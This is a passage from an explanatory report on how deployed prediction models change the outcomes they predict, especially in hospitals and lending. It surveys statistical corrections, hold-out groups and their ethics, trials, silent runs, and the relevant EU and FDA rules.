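All three probabilities come from records made before deployment. Kirev and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is correct on average and give a generalization bound that holds for all the models under consideration at once. With enough old records, a team can therefore find a model whose error after deployment is close to the lowest possible, without deploying any of the models.

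The model with the lowest error is not necessarily good for patients. If the hospital labeled nobody, nobody would receive the extra treatment. The error would be only 0.12, but 120 events would occur instead of 80. In Kirev and colleagues' simulations with very strong feedback, their method reached an accuracy of up to 100% because it predicted a label that its own prediction made certain.

The team has to get a and b from outside its data, because it collected the records before anyone had acted on a prediction. Kirev and colleagues also study teams that know each number only within an interval. They prove that, in the worst case, any learning method has at least an even chance of exceeding the lowest possible error by a quarter of the intervals' total length, however much data it has. If the hospital knew only that the treatment multiplies the risk by between 0.4 and 0.8, the unavoidable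 excess error could be as large as 0.10 for some distribution of patients. The uncertainty matters less at this hospital, because the estimated error of the rule that labels the 200 would vary only between 0.176 and 0.208.

### Confidence intervals for a retrained model

A retrained model has two sources of uncertainty. One is the current sample. The other is the previous model, whose own chance errors changed the data on which the team fitted the new one. The 2025 version of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* presented the first complete method for calculating confidence intervals that include both. For a model with one parameter, the rule is

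variance after the next round = g² · current variance + variance from the new sample

where g is the slope of the response, or how much the next estimate changes when the current one changes by one unit. In the hospital where doctors respond gradually and the scores settle near 0.286, g is −0.40. With 200 high-risk patients in each round, the new sample alone gives a standard error of 0.032. Including the inherited uncertainty eventually raises it to 0.035. A 95% interval that ignored this would contain the stable score only about 93% of the time.

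The 2026 version of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* tested the method on a simulated lender whose higher interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers. With strong feedback (a slope of about 0.57), intervals that ignored inherited uncertainty contained the correct value for the current round 88.8% of the time, close to the 89% that the rule predicts. The full method's intervals contained it 94.7% of the time. Intervals from a model fitted only once contained the stable value 4.4% of the time. In simulations of student support and of routing questions between a language model's fast and slow modes, the slopes were only 0.13 and 0.07, and inherited uncertainty made almost no difference.

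To estimate the slope, a team may have to deploy slightly altered versions of its model alongside the main one, one for each parameter. For example, it might charge slightly different prices in different local markets. As with small random noise, the team learns only how people respond to models similar to the current one, so at a hospital with an alert cut-off the estimated slope could be zero.

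An interval for the stable model also needs an extra margin for the current model's remaining distance from it. Calculating this margin requires assuming that the data distribution responds weakly enough to model changes for retraining to converge from any starting point. Data from a few deployments cannot establish this for all possible models.

### Sets of plausible outcomes

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, however poor the model is. The team uses held-out records to measure how badly each true label fits the model's prediction, and sets a limit that about 90% of these labels meet. For a new case, the set contains every label within the limit. The guarantee assumes new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out records.

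*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves that if the data before and after deployment follow different distributions, the probability that a prediction set contains the true label falls by at most the total-variation distance between them. If the hospital chooses a coverage target of 80%, the method gives "event" for the 200 patients and "no event" for the 800, and these sets are right for 84% of patients before the alert and 80% afterward. If the hospital chooses 90%, the sets for the 200 must contain both labels. The method's sets are then right for 96% of patients both before and after the alert, but only because a set with both labels is always right, and such a set gives no information about the patients for whom the hospital built the model.

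Mahrous and Di Pietro then ask what a team can guarantee once retraining has settled on a stable model. They assume that moving the model by a distance d changes the distribution by at most L · d in total variation. This L measures people's response, unlike the L in Rodemann and colleagues' bound. For a bank that lends to applicants above a cut-off, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes that probability by 10 percentage points and the highest density is 2, L is 0.2.

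If L is 1 or more, no method with limited data can guarantee both the chosen coverage and informative sets in every case. The proof compares two worlds, one where the event is always slightly more likely than the model predicts and one where it is always slightly less likely. If the difference is 0.1 percentage points, the event rates at a forecast of 50% are 50.1% and 49.9%, and it would take hundreds of thousands of records to tell them apart. But repeated retraining pushes the forecast up to 99.9% in the first world and down to 0.1% in the second, so a set that is informative in one is nearly always wrong in the other. This is a worst-case result, so useful sets may still be possible in a particular case where L is above 1.

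If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the team needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as it would without feedback, which is 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9. The team must also know L, which is a limit on the response to every possible model, including models the team has never deployed. A sharp cut-off, such as the one for the hospital's alert, can violate any such limit.

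### Relaxing a threshold step by step

A team can also start with a threshold that is certainly safe and relax it gradually. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, do this for a lender that approves low-risk applications automatically and sends the rest to a human reviewer. At first the lender approves nothing automatically. At every step, it uses the latest data to find the lowest threshold for which

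observed loss + margin for chance + τ · (reduction in the threshold)

is no more than the loss it is willing to accept. The last term allows for the way applicants will respond to the new threshold.

Suppose the acceptable loss is 0.30, the margin for chance is 0.05 and τ is 1.4. If lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.9 would have produced a loss of 0.05 on the latest data, the total is 0.05 + 0.05 + 1.4 × 0.1 = 0.24, so the lender can go ahead. Lowering it to 0.8 with a loss of 0.10 would give 0.10 + 0.05 + 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.43, which is above the limit. Li and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the loss stays within the limit at every step and ends close to it. The loss counts only bad loans that the lender approved automatically, so the guarantee protects the lender but not the applicants it turns down.

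The proof requires τ to be at least the true sensitivity of the loss to changes in the threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity is typically unknown and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the field. They tested the method on real credit records with a response they programmed themselves, so they could check that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. The final loss stayed within the limit even for some smaller values of τ, such as 0.5. A real lender could not check the sensitivity this way and would also have to wait for repayment outcomes after every step. If these take 12 to 36 months, five steps would take 5 to 15 years.

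## Which designs prevent or limit the feedback?

Withholding the score from some patients is the only design that prevents the feedback, because a score that nobody sees cannot change a patient's outcome. The other designs limit the harm by testing whether a model helps patients, predicting what will happen under a stated treatment, or collecting the data needed for a later correction.

| Design | What it provides | What it costs | What it assumes |
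|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-randomized trial | The effect of the model's use on patients | Money, many wards, often years | The result still applies when the trial ends |
| Hold-out group | Outcomes that the score did not influence | Some patients go without a useful score | Doctors treat these patients as if there were no score |
| Prediction under a stated treatment | Risks that stay valid when treatment habits change | Detailed records of patients and treatments | The records include every factor that affects both treatment and outcome |
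| Silent run | Accuracy on live data before anyone acts | A delay before patients can benefit | Conditions stay the same after launch |
| Log of scores, actions and reasons | Data for later corrections | Staff time | Staff record their real reasons |

### Trials of a model's use

A hospital can compare outcomes before and after it launches an alert, but the comparison can show an improvement even if the alert has no effect. Hospitals may adopt an alert because they have just had an unusually bad period. If a hospital normally has about 120 events a month and adopts the alert after a month with 140, the number will probably fall the next month anyway.

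The alert can also change who counts as a case. Suppose a hospital records sepsis in 100 patients, of whom 20 die. An alert then prompts more cultures, and doctors record sepsis in another 50 patients with milder illness, of whom one dies. The death rate among sepsis patients falls from 20% to 14%, although the alert has saved nobody.

A cluster-randomized trial avoids both problems by randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to use the model or not, and comparing the outcomes of all their patients. Randomizing individual patients is simpler, but doctors who see alerts for some patients may learn which signs trigger them and change how they treat the others.

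Randomizing wards takes more patients, because patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. To detect a fall in the event rate from 12% to 8%, a trial that randomizes individuals needs about 880 patients per group. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so the trial needs about 1,750 patients, or 18 wards, per group.

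Arabi and colleagues published a trial of this kind in *JAMA* in December 2024. It covered about 60,000 patients in five Saudi hospitals, where 45 wards switched on a sepsis alert at randomly chosen times. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Patients on wards with the alert on were 15% less likely to die in the hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Because every ward eventually switched on the alert, these patients were more likely to come from the later months, which included much of the coronavirus pandemic. The result therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for changes over time.

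Wilson and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in the *BMJ* in 2021. They randomized 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury at six US hospitals, and doctors received alerts about only half of them. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a worse injury, compared with 20.9% of the others. The alert was accurate almost by definition, because it appeared when a patient's blood tests met the standard criteria for the injury. In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 13% of the patients, 15.6% died with the alert and 8.6% without it. Chance can produce such differences in a subgroup, but the trial gives no reason to assume that an accurate alert is harmless.

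Balcarcel and colleagues favor cluster-randomized trials but point out that they are often expensive, hard to organize or unethical. A trial can take several years, and by then the patients or the model may have changed. Its result may not apply at other hospitals. A trial measures the effect of a model together with the way staff use it, so changing either one weakens the evidence. A trial also doesn't keep the model's scores correct, although the wards without the model serve as a hold-out group until the trial ends.

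### How large should a hold-out group be?

A team can avoid the errors of naive retraining by refitting the model on outcomes from a permanent hold-out group. If the team chooses the group at random, it also doesn't need weights to correct for doctors' choices. The group's outcomes show what happens under standard care, including any treatment doctors give without a score.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose the size of the group by balancing two costs. People in the group have worse outcomes because their doctors do not see the score. If the group is too small, everyone else has worse outcomes because the updated model is inaccurate. With N people, of whom n are held out, the total cost is

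k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost per person without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score fitted to n people.

Suppose the event rate is k₁ = 0.12 in the hold-out group and k₂(n) = 0.08 + 1/n among everyone else, where n is the size of the hold-out group. For 100,000 patients, the total number of events is lowest when n is √(100,000/0.04), or about 1,580. The hold-out group then has 63 more events than it would with a perfect score, and the score's inaccuracy causes another 63 among everyone else. With four times as many patients, the best group is only twice as large, so its share falls from 1.6% to 0.8%. Holding out 790 patients too many adds about 11 events, while holding out 790 too few adds about 32, so it is safer to choose too large a group than too small a one.

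Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score, in a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year. If the developers refitted the score every five years, each round would cover 400,000 pregnancies, and the best hold-out group would have about 10,300 women (90% confidence interval 8,100 to 12,400). A second method, which assumes less about how accuracy improves with more data, gave 13,300. The two methods gave almost the same expected number of cases, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little. The researchers did not have the original ASPRE data and estimated the gain in accuracy from synthetic records.

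If a team updates the model often enough and chooses the size of the hold-out group well, the excess cost over a perfect score provably grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population size. If the team never updates the model or retrains it naively, the excess cost grows at least in proportion to N. A population 1,000 times as large would have 100 times the excess cost with a hold-out group, but at least about 1,000 times without one. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually and that a score's benefit depends only on its average error.

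Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that methods without a hold-out group cannot in general match those with one, because the recorded outcomes are consistent with many different values of the untreated risk. The argument is convincing if the team has no other information. If the team also knows who received treatment, why, and how well it works, it may be able to recover the untreated risk without a hold-out group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that records of complex medical decisions are good enough for this.

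A hold-out group also fails if the model influences the care of the people in it. Doctors may remember what usually produces a high score and apply that knowledge to patients whose scores they cannot see. Assigning some doctors only to held-out patients would reduce this problem.

### Is it ethical to withhold a useful score?

The main objection to a hold-out group is that a doctor should use any information that would help the patient. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* accepts that a hold-out group may violate this duty to individual patients. In the ASPRE example, the published estimates imply that the 10,300 women in the group would have about 17 to 32 more cases of pre-eclampsia than if their doctors had used the score.

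Supporters reply that without a hold-out group, the score becomes inaccurate for everyone. In the same example, the updated score would prevent roughly 630 to 1,230 cases among the other 390,000 women, compared with using no score. The held-out women would also receive normal care and could still take aspirin.

This reply shows that a hold-out group can reduce the total number of cases, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the women who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that if leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, a team must accept a less accurate model. They consider hold-out groups easier to justify when the outcome is not life-threatening and ordinary care already finds most cases, as with tooth decay, and by that standard septic shock is a much harder case.

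How the team chooses the group also matters. A simple random sample represents the population best, but doctors would not ask the patients for consent. Choosing whole hospitals or areas at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but care would depend on where people live. Volunteers can consent, but they are rarely typical, so a model fitted to them may be less accurate for everyone else. Even with their consent, the hospital would have to protect them from serious risks.

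### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Another option is a model that estimates a patient's risk under each available treatment. In the invented hospital, it would give doctors a risk of 0.40 with standard care and 0.20 with the extra treatment. The predictions can still change outcomes, but they stay correct when doctors begin to treat more or fewer patients, because they do not depend on the treated share π(X).

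Ordinary models do not provide such estimates. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways of handling past treatment, each of which can mislead.

One design includes treatment as an input to the model. PREDICT, a New Zealand model based on more than 400,000 people, predicts a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs. If a doctor changes the entry for the drugs to "no", the predicted risk falls to 11%. The drugs probably don't raise her risk, but people who take them are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include.

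Another design fits the model only to people who received the treatment, or only to those who did not. A review of 58 studies that developed or tested models of outcomes on ECMO found that all included only patients who had received it, although 11 aimed mainly to help doctors decide whom to put on it. Doctors had already chosen these patients for ECMO, so the patients may differ from those still waiting for a decision.

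A model that ignores treatment can mislead doctors about who needs care. One model predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. If doctors had sent such patients home because of this prediction, the patients would have lost the care that made their risk low.

To estimate risk under a stated treatment, a team needs records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and of when each patient started and stopped treatment. The team should use inputs measured before treatment began and follow patients from the treatment decision onward. If the records omit something that doctors relied on, the estimates are subject to unmeasured confounding. Randomized trials avoid this confounding at the start of treatment, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patients, and some participants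 stop taking their treatment.

A team can also take the treatment's effect from published trials, as Sperrin and colleagues did in 2026 in a two-component model of cardiovascular risk. The first component is an ordinary model that predicts a person's risk at the first visit if current treatment continues. The second adjusts this risk for changes in blood pressure, cholesterol and weight, using effects estimated from earlier research.

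In their example, Jane, a 65-year-old woman with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140, has a ten-year risk of 16.9%. According to the published evidence, each additional unit of blood pressure multiplies the rate of cardiovascular disease by 1.025. Lowering her pressure to 120 therefore divides the rate by 1.025²⁰, or about 1.64, and reduces her risk to 10.7%.

The researchers tested the two-component model on records from half of a group of 4 million British patients. Its predictions differed from the estimated true risks by about 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.5 points for a simpler model that fixed the effects of all three risk factors at their published values. Separating the components therefore improved calibration.

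This result does not show that the assumed treatment effects are right, because the researchers used the same effects to work out what would have happened to patients whose treatment changed. They also tried the weighting method of Keogh and van Geloven, which relies on people who kept to a treatment plan. The model then appeared miscalibrated, but a small number of patients had most of the weight. When the researchers tried to estimate the treatments' effects from the same records, some effects came out in the wrong direction, and they suspect unmeasured confounding. The problem may therefore lie in the weighting check rather than the model, but this leaves no good test of the model's predictions under treatment.

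A treatment effect estimated elsewhere can be wrong for a particular hospital. Suppose the invented hospital treats all 200 high-risk patients, whose true untreated risk is 0.40, and relies on a trial in which the treatment halved the risk. If the treatment lowers their risk by only a quarter, the recorded event rate is 0.30. The team would double this and estimate an untreated risk of 0.60.

### What a silent run can show

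In a silent run, the model computes scores for current patients, but nobody sees them. The team can then measure the model's accuracy on live data without feedback from its predictions. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) did this with 12 models at Stanford's hospitals. When a doctor ordered a blood test, a model predicted whether the result would be abnormal. The run lasted five weeks, and the computing cost less than $300.

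In the silent run, all 12 models had a lower AUC than on historical records, by about 0.05 on average. The AUC for abnormal sodium, for example, fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Feedback cannot explain the fall, because no prediction had influenced anyone's care. Corbin and colleagues suggest that patients may have changed, or that some data in the historical records were not yet available when the live models made their predictions. Without the silent run, the hospital could have compared the sodium model's AUC after launch with the historical 0.79 and wrongly blamed feedback for this decline.

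A silent run cannot show whether doctors will act on the score, whether their actions will help, or how feedback will change the data. Corbin and colleagues' models, for example, are meant to discourage tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, they will stop ordering the most predictable tests, and the models will look less accurate on those that remain.

A silent run measures accuracy without feedback only if no similar model is already in use. If the invented hospital silently tested a replacement while the old alert was active, a new score that correctly estimated patients' risk without treatment would look too high. The team would have to test the replacement on a hold-out group instead.

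### Recording scores, actions and reasons

To correct for feedback later, a team needs to know what the model predicted, what staff did and why. Corbin and colleagues' system stores each score with the patient's identifier, the time and the inputs, and adds the outcome once it is known. It can also randomize which scores doctors see. If a team replaces its model without having stored the scores, it may be unable to tell which patients received an alert.

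Recording the reasons for treatment decisions helps because a correction has to account for why some patients went untreated. A note such as "looks worse than the score suggests" would show what doctors saw at the bedside. But busy staff may enter whichever reason is quickest, and a wrong reason can make the correction less accurate.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues object that even a complete record of treatment would not show how much the score influenced each decision. This matters if the team wants to estimate the risk under ordinary care without the score, because some patients would have received the treatment anyway. It matters less if the team wants to estimate the risk without the treatment, because that estimate depends on why patients were treated but not on whether the score was one of the reasons.

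Another design fixes in advance what staff must do for each score, so that the reason for treatment is always known. But doctors would lose some freedom. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write that in the United Kingdom, prescribing the action would also bring a score under medical device rules, so developers present many scores as information only.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after launch. Developers must minimize the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" and take measures against any such loops (European Commission, *Article 15*).

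The clause is not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, moved the start of Article 15 to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices, it starts on August 2, 2028. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes. The European Commission may relax some requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

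Even then, the clause may not cover the hypothetical hospital. Its model stays fixed after launch, so it does not continue to learn, and the alert changes patients' outcomes but not the model's inputs. If the hospital refitted the model every year, the old model's influence would enter the training data, but it is unclear whether replacing the model yearly counts as continued learning.

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused. In December 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes future updates to an AI device and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance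 of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift from changes in their inputs and outputs. The request created no new duties. Monitoring inputs and outputs would miss the effect of an alert that changes only patients' outcomes. Some software that only advises doctors is not covered by the FDA's device rules.

Many journals expect researchers to follow reporting guidelines. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024 for studies of prediction models, covers how researchers handled treatments that patients had received. Balcarcel and colleagues note that it doesn't require researchers to report how predictions and the resulting treatments might affect a model after launch. Van Geloven and colleagues want guidelines to require a "prediction estimand", which states the treatment under which each predicted risk holds. Van Amsterdam and others made a similar request in a letter responding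 to TRIPOD+AI, asking that researchers name the treatment decisions a model is meant to inform and say how they expect those decisions to change.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that regulators monitor predictive accuracy instead of patients' outcomes, and their criticism still seems largely justified. Article 15 requires developers to declare their systems' accuracy and keep performance consistent throughout the systems' lifetime. Under a literal reading, the hypothetical hospital's successful alert would look like a failure because its AUC fell.

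The preamble to the EU's AI Act, as given by the AI Act Explorer, says developers should have to report deaths and serious damage to health that result from the use of their systems. But someone must first connect the harm to the system. In the radiotherapy example, each extra death matched the model's prediction, so no single death would have looked like an incident.
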